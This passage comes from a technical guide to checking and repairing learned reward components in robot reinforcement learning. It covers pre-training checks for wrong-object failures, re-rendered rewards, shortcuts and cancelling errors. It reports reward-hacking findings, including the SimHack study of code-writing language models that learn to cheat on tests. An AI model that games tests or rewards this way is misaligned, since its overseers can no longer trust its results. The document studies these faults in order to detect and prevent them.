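Training a full network doesn't follow the formula exactly. The formula uses the initial policy's rollouts and the reward gain that Robometer training reached, and it predicts a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures. The measured rise over all eight runs was 10.2 points. For the completion signal, the formula predicts a 2.5-point fall, but the measured change was a 1.9-point rise, too small to distinguish from zero. The formula therefore predicts the direction of large changes better than their size.

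### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the condition into a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. On a physical robot, a person would have to watch the videos and label the outcomes.

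The fourth step requires judging which rollouts a failure replaces, since those are the ones to compare it with. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so the comparison is with the overall mean. The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a similar cube, the decoy, stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. In one scene with a nearly red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% did after the researchers swapped the two cubes. Stacking the decoy therefore replaces stacking the correct cube, so the comparison is with successes.

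The researchers applied the check in nine studies:

| Study | Mean score, wrong-object failures | Mean score, competing rollouts | Predicted to increase? | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
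| Drawer, Robometer, different initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes* | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target in first position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in second position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target in first position, two decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

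Asterisks mark the two predictions made after training; the other seven were made before it. All nine were correct, meaning the reward produced more wrong-object failures than the simulator's own completion signal only where the check flagged it. The rise from 14% to 16% in the fifth row was no larger than under the completion signal.

In the stacking task, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. When the decoy was in that position, training on Robometer's reward raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training on the same reward removed these failures and raised success to 88%.

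The table also shows that the check's result depends heavily on the choice of competing rollouts. In all three stacking studies with the original Robometer reward, wrong-object stacks scored above the overall mean, which was between 0.30 and 0.34. An engineer who compared against that mean would have raised two false alarms. In the drawer task, comparing with successes would have been just as misleading, because wrong-object failures clearly outscored successes in only one of the four studies that the check correctly flagged. An engineer therefore has to find out how the policy chooses between outcomes, for example by swapping the objects, before relying on the check.

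The nine correct predictions are also limited evidence, because they cover only two simulated tasks and eight of them use Robometer in some form. The initial policies could already complete the tasks some of the time. A policy that starts from random movements might never open a drawer, which would leave nothing to compare.

### Putting the other objects back

The "re-rendered reward" in the table is Luo and colleagues' repair, which uses a state edit. After each rollout, they restore the simulator state for each of the eight frames and move every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position. The robot and the named object stay where they were. They then render the frames again and score them with the same reward model.

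If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. On the initial policy's rollouts, the mean score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

Training on these scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on the completion signal. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and there were no more wrong-object stacks. On the physical robot, policies trained in simulation with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate of the ordinary Robometer policies.

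As a sham edit, the researchers also ran the procedure without moving any objects back. In the stacking task, the three policies trained this way ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 rollouts, compared with 26 for the initial policy. In the drawer task, one such policy opened the wrong drawer in 133 of 512 rollouts, up from 72. Rendering the frames again therefore does not explain the improvement.

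A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any unnamed object moves more than a millimetre, failed in the drawer task. The initial policy also moved another drawer more than a millimetre in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on this rule reduced successes to 25.

The re-rendered reward needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It would need changes to suit a "collision" component, because putting back a shelf that the robot knocked over could remove the evidence of the collision.

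### Adapting the check to a labelled component

Luo and colleagues tested whole rewards. The version below extends their test to a single component, and no published work has tested this extension. The engineer checks whether, among rollouts with the same factor value, the component scores some higher for an unrelated reason.

If the total reward R is a weighted sum of components, then so is the gap that determines whether outcome c becomes more common:

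E₀[R | c] − E₀[R] = Σᵢ wᵢ (E₀[rᵢ | c] − E₀[rᵢ])

Here each rᵢ is component i's total over a rollout. The engineer can compute how much "collision" contributes to this gap, then compute what that contribution would have been if the component had matched its label.

In this invented example, the "collision" component reads only speed. Each rollout has 100 steps, and a fast rollout has 30 fast steps:

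| Kind of rollout | Share | Steps with contact | Claimed total | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no contact | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, no contact | 20% | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Slow, contact | 5% | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Fast, contact | 15% | 10 | −10 | −30 |

Rollouts with ten contact steps should all have the same total, but the slow ones get 0 and the fast ones get −30. The component therefore gives slow rollouts higher totals for a reason unrelated to contact. It also gives slow rollouts higher totals among those without contact.

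The mean claimed total is −2, so a component that matched its label would score slow collisions 8 points below average, and training would make them rarer. The mean measured total is −10.5, so the actual component scores them 10.5 points above average. If the other components treat all four kinds of rollout alike, training will make slow collisions more common.

To limit false alarms, the engineer should compare only the features on the claim sheet's "must ignore" list. A difference between rollouts doesn't show what caused it, so the engineer should confirm the cause by editing the speed while keeping C the same.

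A simulator makes this version cheaper to run than the original, because the factor function provides the labels.

### Checkpoints and the final policy

Early rollouts contain only the initial policy's behaviour. Training can produce new behaviour that the formula cannot predict, so the engineer needs to repeat the test during training.

Luo and colleagues tested five Robometer runs every ten iterations. The runs started from a policy that already had some training on learned rewards. After 10, 20, 30 and 40 iterations, success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and wrong-object failures by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. Stopping early would have limited the rise in wrong-object failures but given up most of the gain in success.

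Comparing a reward with the true outcome at checkpoints can expose a more complete failure. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated arm whose training reward was a vision-language model's judgement of whether the arm had assembled a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task, so a chart of that reward labelled "task success" would have wrongly shown steady improvement.

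The check on early rollouts also doesn't tell engineers when a fault will become common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied this in 325 training runs of language models that write code and can cheat on the tests. They recorded the first step at which a model cheated in at least half of its answers. A model that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The timing also varied with the order of the training problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, and between repeated runs with identical settings. These runs didn't use robot rewards, but the result is a reason to spread checkpoints over all of training and to test more than one run.

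Testing on the states that the final policy visits matters most to anyone who will read its component charts, but a good result applies only to that policy. McKinney and colleagues froze rewards learned in HalfCheetah, the simulated running task, and used them to train new policies from scratch. The longer the original policy had trained between rounds of data collection, the better it performed, but the worse the new policies did. The researchers suggest that the reward was learned mostly from good running and gave poor guidance to a policy just starting to train.

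In a second experiment, agents earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The original agents rarely entered the other room, so the reward network had little data about it and sometimes gave high rewards there by mistake. Some new agents pursued those rewards and earned almost nothing under the true reward. If engineers plan to reuse a component, they should train at least one new policy on it and repeat the edits on the states that policy visits.

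They should also test beyond the planned length of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on repaired rewards in three simulated tasks. The new policies did nearly as well as possible in all three. But in the one that involved managing a patient's blood glucose, performance got worse when training ran for substantially more steps than the researchers had used to repair the reward.

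### Training against one component

In a full reward, one component can hide a fault in another. If "progress" keeps the robot moving towards the delivery point, the robot may never reach a distant corner where "collision" gives odd values. Training a policy on one component alone removes that restraint and also lets small errors add up, as they did when Tien and colleagues' simulated arm learned to spin.

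Grimm and Singh use such policies to learn how to split a reward. They keep one policy for each component and estimate how much of component i the policy for component j collects:

Uᵢ(πⱼ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ) | πⱼ]

where γ is again the discount on later rewards.

An engineer can use the same table to test labels, but large values outside the diagonal don't by themselves mean a label is wrong. For example, a robot that pursues "progress" has to use energy. The engineer should therefore compute a second table, replacing each component's output with its claimed value based on its factor function. If the "progress" policy totals −12 for "collision" but never touches anything, the two tables will disagree.

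For a penalty, maximising the component is often uninformative. The robot can avoid every "collision" penalty by standing still. A more useful search, again an extension of the published work, rewards the policy for the difference between the component and its claimed value f:

d = r − f

For "collision", f is −C, so d = r + C. A policy that maximises d reaches states where there is contact but the component fails to penalise it. With the component that reads only speed, this policy earns 1 point for each step it pushes slowly against a shelf. A policy that maximises −d reaches states where the component gives a penalty without contact, and earns 1 point per step by driving fast in an empty aisle. The engineer should set differences within the tolerance to zero. Otherwise a policy could collect 10 points in 100 steps from errors of 0.1 that the claim allows.

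Every state found this way is one the robot can reach through its own actions, so the engineer doesn't have to reject states with overlapping shelves or floating boxes. But the searches take a lot of compute. Ten components with two searches each require 20 training runs, and each run should be repeated with different random seeds. Grimm and Singh reduce the compute their own method needs by updating the policies gradually as the components change, instead of retraining them from scratch each time. An engineer with limited compute could start with the components that have the largest weights or that failed an earlier test.

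If a search finds no fault, the policy may have trained badly. The engineer can check this by replacing the component with one that has a known fault, such as the speed reader, and running the same search. If the policy still doesn't learn to push against shelves, its failure to find a fault in the real component is little evidence that the component is correct.

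## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing it

The "collision" component in the worked example failed three of its four tests. It changed too little on contact, and it responded to extra power and to a nearby obstacle, both of which it should ignore. Retraining the network straight away would be premature, because the edits or the claim could be at fault instead. The engineer can check the possible causes in this order, which leaves the expensive checks until last:

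| Possible cause | What the engineer would observe | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect of the edit | Something else changed too, and a cleaner edit removes the response | Correct the edit |
| Real coupling between factors | Another factor changes however the engineer makes the edit, and the component changes by the amount the factor functions predict | Correct the claim |
| Unfamiliar state | The response occurs only far from the training data, or retrained copies of the network disagree about it | Add data or narrow the claim |
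| Shortcut | The response also occurs on familiar states, and the total reward is wrong too | Break the link in the training data |
| Cancelling errors | Another component has the opposite error, so the total is right | Train each component on its own signal |

Skipping a check can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose an outdated contact list leaves the factor function C at 0 while the robot touches a shelf. Five retrained copies may all correctly output −1, and their agreement would look like evidence of a shortcut.

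The last three causes mostly concern learned components. If a hand-written component still fails once the engineer has checked the edit and the claim, the next step is to read its code.

### Side effects and couplings

Suppose the engineer added 100 watts by raising the robot's speed from 0.5 to 2 metres per second. Each wheel has a torque of 3.33 N·m and now turns at 20 rad/s instead of 5, so total power rises from 33 to 133 watts. This edit changes speed as well as power.

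A cleaner edit keeps the speed unchanged and raises the torque to 13.33 N·m per wheel, which also adds 100 watts. To stop the robot from accelerating, the engineer applies a backward force of 200 newtons to its body. If "collision" now stays at 0, its earlier response of 0.25 was to speed. The component is still at fault, because speed is also on its "must ignore" list, but the engineer now knows which input to investigate.

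The contact edit also has a side effect, because putting the shelf 3 centimetres ahead brings an obstacle closer. Suppose the "obstacle closer" edit is the matching near miss at 6 centimetres. The output falls by 0.60 with contact and by 0.30 without, so contact itself accounts for only 0.30. The component's recovery is therefore closer to 30% than 60%. A sham edit changes the output by only 0.01, so the editing procedure does not explain the falls.

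The engineer checks for a coupling by looking at the factor functions. C stays at 0 both when the robot speeds up in a clear aisle and when it stops short of the shelf, so neither response reflects a real link with contact.

A real link between two rewards can look like a fault. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. Lu and colleagues trained a network to split this game's reward into three parts, for ghosts, pills and dots, and to learn a mask for each part that selects the relevant areas of the image. The masks for ghosts and pills often looked alike, which the researchers attribute to the link between the two rewards. An engineer could test this with a two-by-two design that varies whether the player has recently eaten a pill and whether a ghost is present. A recently eaten pill should change the "ghost" reward when the player touches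 a ghost, but have no effect on it when ghosts are far away.

### Judging whether a state is unfamiliar

A network's output on a state unlike its training data may depend on little more than how it happened to extrapolate. Three methods can check for this, but each can mislead when used alone.

The first is to measure the distance from the edited state to the nearest training example. The engineer divides the difference in each measurement by that measurement's standard deviation in the log, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared results. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.2 metres per second for speed, 20 kilograms for load and 1 metre for clearance. If the nearest logged step differs from the edited state by 0.1 metres per second, 10 kilograms and 0.5 metres, the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.87.

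To judge this number, the engineer can compute the same distance for ordinary logged steps, using only neighbours from other episodes because successive steps are nearly identical. If 95% of those distances are below 1.0, the edited state is unremarkable. A fast robot with a load 100 kilograms heavier than in any logged fast step would have a distance of at least 5. The measure doesn't detect unusual values of features it leaves out, such as floor colour.

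The second is to train several copies of the network on the same data from different random seeds. If five copies output between −0.24 and −0.26 for the fast robot in an empty aisle, the training data and the network's design largely determine that answer. If their outputs for the heavily loaded robot range from +0.1 to −0.8, the data don't determine the answer. Similar networks can extrapolate in the same way, so the copies may agree even on an unfamiliar state. They may also disagree because some learned the shortcut and others the factor, so disagreement doesn't rule out a shortcut.

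The third is to reach the edited state through a short simulated rollout. The engineer lets the robot accelerate along an empty aisle from 0.5 to 2 metres per second over two seconds, instead of setting the speed directly, so that the wheel speeds, camera frames and stored history are consistent. The robot travels 2.5 metres during this run, so the engineer compares it with a slow run that ends at the same place. If "collision" is still 0.25 lower in the fast run, an artificial combination of values did not cause the response.

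### Whether failures on unnatural states count

When a component fails only on states that never arise in normal use, one can argue that the test was unfair. Atrey and colleagues made a similar objection to saliency maps based on images a game could never produce. But a failure in an unusual but simple situation can show that a network learned the wrong rule.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested policies, not reward components, on an expanded version of HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, because a lower score on a harder game might only reflect the difficulty. In an online study with 15 modified games, people's scores rose on 13, fell slightly on one and fell clearly on Ms.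 Pac-Man with a new maze.

The policies did much worse. Even IMPALA, an agent with a larger network that did relatively well overall, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and stopping all the cars makes crossing trivial. Five of the six image-based agents scored roughly 27 to 34 with moving traffic but below 8 with the cars stopped. IMPALA's score rose from 33 to 35.

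Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. The human scores make it unlikely that the modified games are just harder, but the agents had never seen stationary traffic, so they may instead have failed to extrapolate to an unfamiliar state. The right repair depends on the cause, because breaking a correlation in the data fixes a shortcut, while failure on unfamiliar states calls for data that covers more of them.

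A reasonable rule is to count a failure against a reward component's label if the robot could reach the state through its own actions or through events the claim covers. This applies even if the state is rare in the log, because a trained policy may go there often. If the state is impossible in the simulator, the failure is not evidence against the label. If it is possible but outside the intended use, such as a load above the robot's limit, the engineer can state that limit in the claim.

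The fast robot in an empty aisle counts under this rule because the robot can reach that state in two seconds and the component's response to it is stable across copies.

### Potential-based shaping

The response to a nearby shelf has another possible explanation. The component may include potential-based shaping, the extra term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

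Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If Φ is 0 at the end of an episode, the total is −Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

This argument excuses the policy but not the label, because a chart shows the reward at each step, before the shaping terms have cancelled.

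The engineer can test for shaping by parking the robot 6 centimetres from a shelf. The state then stays the same, so the shaping term is (γ − 1)Φ(s). With γ = 0.99 and Φ = −0.4, that is only +0.004 per step. If the failed component instead outputs −0.30 on every parked step, it is penalising nearness itself, and 100 steps at a loading bay reduce the robot's total reward by 30 points. That could change the best policy, so the failure can't be dismissed as shaping. The same reasoning applies to speed if the component outputs −0.25 at every step of a drive at constant speed.

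If the parked robot had received almost no penalty, the engineer could have kept the component and renamed it something like "change in crash risk". If Φ was known, the engineer could instead have subtracted the shaping term.

### Shortcuts and cancelling errors

The component's responses to speed and nearness are now likely to be shortcuts, because both variables correlate with contact in the training data and both responses occur in states the robot can reach. The strongest way to confirm this is to retrain the network on data in which speed and nearness no longer predict contact. If the responses disappear, the correlation caused them.

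Before retraining, the engineer should check the other components for an opposite error. When the robot speeds up and draws 100 more watts, "collision" falls by 0.25 instead of staying at 0, while "energy" falls by 0.48 instead of 0.50. With weights of 1, the total falls by 0.73 instead of 0.50, so the errors don't cancel. If "energy" had fallen by only 0.25, the total would have been right, and half the energy penalty would have appeared under "collision".

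When a network learns its reward components from the total reward alone, errors in the components can cancel each other out in the sum. More data of the same kind won't remove these errors, because the predicted total is already correct.

Lu and colleagues give an example from a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for landing on a monster. The network learned to split the reward from the total alone, and in one state, with the treasure to the right and the monster to the left, it predicted:

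| Move | "Treasure" output | "Monster" output | Sum | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.288 | −0.290 | 1.998 | 2 |
| Down | 0.280 | −0.262 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Left | 0.287 | −2.189 | −1.902 | −2 |
| Up | 0.312 | −0.295 | 0.017 | 0 |

The sums are nearly right, but "treasure" is about 0.3 too high and "monster" is usually about 0.3 too low. A chart would show a small treasure reward on moves that reach nothing.

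A response matrix can miss this kind of error because it records changes in output, and a constant offset cancels when one output is subtracted from another. For example, going from "down" to "right" raises the "treasure" output by 2.008, almost exactly the expected 2. The engineer therefore also needs to compare the outputs themselves with the values on the claim sheet. The sheet for "collision" requires an output within 0.1 of 0 when there is no contact, so an offset of 0.3 would fail.

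### Renaming the component or computing it directly

Renaming a component is the easiest repair, and it works when the component measures something well defined under the wrong name. The failed "collision" component is a poor candidate because it mixes contact, nearness and speed. A plausible new name, "crash risk", would need its own factor function, such as the probability of contact within the next two seconds, and the component would have to pass a new test against that function. Renaming also leaves the reward unchanged, so the policy would still lose points for driving fast in an empty aisle.

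If training is entirely in simulation, the engineer can replace the network with −C, computed from the simulator's state. The finished policy can still run on a physical robot because it doesn't use the reward after training. Training on the simulator's completion signal worked well in Luo and colleagues' drawer task.

Engineers still need a learned component to score real recordings or to continue training on a physical robot that lacks suitable sensors. Computing the component directly also weakens the test, because the component then shares its code with the factor function. For an independent check, someone else has to write a second factor function.

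### Removing inputs

Removing speed from the feature vector may not be enough, because a network that receives several camera frames can still estimate speed from the movement between them. Nearness to a shelf is harder to remove, because the network may need it to predict whether the robot will hit the shelf. Tien and colleagues' feeding task had the same problem, because its shortcut used an input that mattered.

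A more thorough version replaces the image with a list of objects and their positions. Blüml and colleagues tested several policies with object-based inputs. Colour changes barely affected them, whereas an ordinary image-based agent's score in Boxing fell from 99 to −1 when the player's character turned red. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops. The best object-based agents, which choose actions with decision trees, kept their losses below 30% on only 9 of the 15 games.

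Object lists remove shortcuts based on appearance but leave those based on position. In Pong, the list still includes the opponent's paddle, which agents can follow instead of the ball. A "collision" component that receives a list of objects could likewise still penalise the robot for being near a shelf, regardless of the shelf's colour. Luo and colleagues' re-rendered reward removes information more selectively, but it would need changes to work for the "collision" component.

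### Adding paired edited examples

Edited states can also serve as training data, with C supplying the labels. For "collision", the engineer wants pairs in which contact changes while speed stays the same, and wants distance to be a poor guide to contact as well. With steps of 0.1 seconds, four placements of the shelf achieve both:

| Speed | Distance to shelf | Distance travelled if unobstructed | C |
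|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3 cm | 5 cm | 1 |
| 0.5 m/s | 6 cm | 5 cm | 0 |
| 2 m/s | 15 cm | 20 cm | 1 |
| 2 m/s | 25 cm | 20 cm | 0 |

The table assumes that a robot that hits the shelf still touches it at the end of the step. Half of the cases at each speed end in contact, so speed alone doesn't predict contact. The near miss at 6 centimetres is closer than the collision at 15, so a rule that penalises every nearby shelf fails too. The network has to combine speed and distance to get all four cases right.

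In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used paired examples to train models that give each robot video a single score for task progress, from 1 to 5. Most of the available videos showed successes, so they created failures by *counterfactual relabelling*, which keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress for putting the pepper on a shelf and as no success for cleaning the pot. The researchers also cut successful videos short to create examples of incomplete tasks.

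They measured the average error of the smaller of their two models on 2,831 test examples that people had checked. The second column of figures covers RoboArena, a collection of real robot trials with natural failures:

| Training data | Error on the whole test set | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

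The added examples reduced the overall error by 42% but made almost no difference on RoboArena. All three versions had already trained on natural failures from other RoboArena trials. Much of the overall gain came from test videos whose failures the researchers had created by the same two methods, so the gain is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

The larger model also helped train policies. On a physical robot arm, it raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5% to 50% and at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, with 20 trials for each result. Rewards from a person raised success to 75% and 90%, respectively.

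Paired examples can introduce new shortcuts. If every shelf in the "contact" examples casts a shadow on the robot and no shelf in the others does, the network can learn to detect the shadow instead of the contact. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses a similar problem in reward models for language models. It trains on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant attribute, and also on pairs of answers to an unrelated question, labelled as ties. If the model has learned to reward bullet points, the ties train it not to reward them when the content is irrelevant. For "collision", the engineer can add examples of shadows without contact and contact without shadows, and let C label both.

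### Training for separation

Another repair changes the training objective so that each component uses only the information it needs. Lu and colleagues call their version causal state distillation. A mask selects part of the state for each component, and training encourages three properties:

| Property | Meaning | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The selected parts contain enough information to predict the reward | Minimise the error of the summed predictions |
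| Sparsity | Each mask lets through as little as possible | Maximise H(s \| αᵢ), the uncertainty about the full state s given the selected part αᵢ |
| Orthogonality | Different masks select different information | Minimise I(αᵢ; αⱼ), the information that two parts share |

In Gopher, adding this method's sparsity and orthogonality objectives reduced the share of the state that the masks let through from 49% to about 11%. The agent chose the same action from the masked state as from the full one 84.6% of the time, up from 79.9%. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the rewards are coupled, the objectives reduced the share from 93% to 44%, but agreement fell from 88.2% to 65.8%. Separating the factors therefore seems to do more harm when they depend on each other.

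The orthogonality scores are hard to use because the paper contradicts itself on whether higher or lower is better. None of these scores measures how a component responds to an edit, so the components would still need a response matrix.

Separation also worked better with more informative training signals in the treasure grid. When the network learned from the total reward alone, its mask for the treasure still let through the monster's position. Training on the two separate rewards gave an average mask error of 0.51, compared with 1.91 for training on the total. One version predicts long-term values and the other predicts rewards, so the comparison isn't exact. The masks for both rewards rightly include the agent's position, because neither reward can be predicted without it.

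*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents CausalRM, a method that trains reward models for language models to separate their internal representation into two parts. The model predicts the reward from only one part. A second predictor tries to recover human preferences from the other part, and training removes the information that lets it succeed.

In tests on mathematical answers, changing only the final answer from right to wrong lowered CausalRM's score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a standard model. The reverse edit raised the score in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the standard model. To test whether the models responded to an irrelevant feature, the researchers trained dialogue models on data in which a stock opening phrase appeared in 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When the phrase later appeared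 equally often in both, CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than that of a version trained on clean data, and the standard model's was 11.4 points lower.

Separation still requires varied data. A shortcut that predicts preferences throughout the training data can't be distinguished from a relevant feature, and CausalRM's second predictor would push it into the part that determines the reward. The paper's proof that the method can recover the right features assumes that irrelevant features vary enough between training environments. Edits can supply that variation for a reward component.

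A repair can also suppress the response an engineer wants to keep. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the representation without dividing it, lost only 4.0 points in the test with the stock phrase, but its score moved the right way in only 29.1% and 27.6% of cases in the mathematics tests. The stock-phrase and mathematics tests used separately trained models, but they illustrate why the engineer has to remeasure on-target recovery after reducing an off-target response.

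### Retesting the repaired component

After a repair, the engineer should fill in the whole response matrix again and add kinds of edit not used in the repair. New examples of the same edit aren't enough, because if every training pair used a grey shelf directly ahead, the network could learn a rule that works only for grey shelves directly ahead and still pass a test on 1,000 more such pairs.

For the repaired "collision" component, the new edits could include a person instead of a shelf, a scrape along the robot's side, a collision while reversing, and a load that sticks out and hits a wall. Each changes C in a way the four training placements did not. Edits that leave C at 0 should also be new, such as a nearby wall parallel to the robot's path.

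RoboReward's training data included many videos with changed instructions, yet Luo and colleagues found that its larger model still confused the middle and upper drawers of the same cabinet. A benchmark built from the same kinds of changes had ranked that model first of 22. CausalRM's answer edits are a better example of a retest because its training method did not use them.

The engineer should choose the held-out edits before starting the repair. If the component fails one of these edits and the engineer adds that edit to the training data, the next retest needs a new edit, because the old one is no longer an independent test. Blüml and colleagues likewise warn that as more people use HackAtari, agents may become fitted to its particular modifications.

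Changing a component changes the reward, so the engineer has to train a new policy and repeat the edits on the states it visits. For example, once "collision" no longer penalises speed, the robot may start driving fast, and the component will have to correctly score fast near misses that the old policy avoided.
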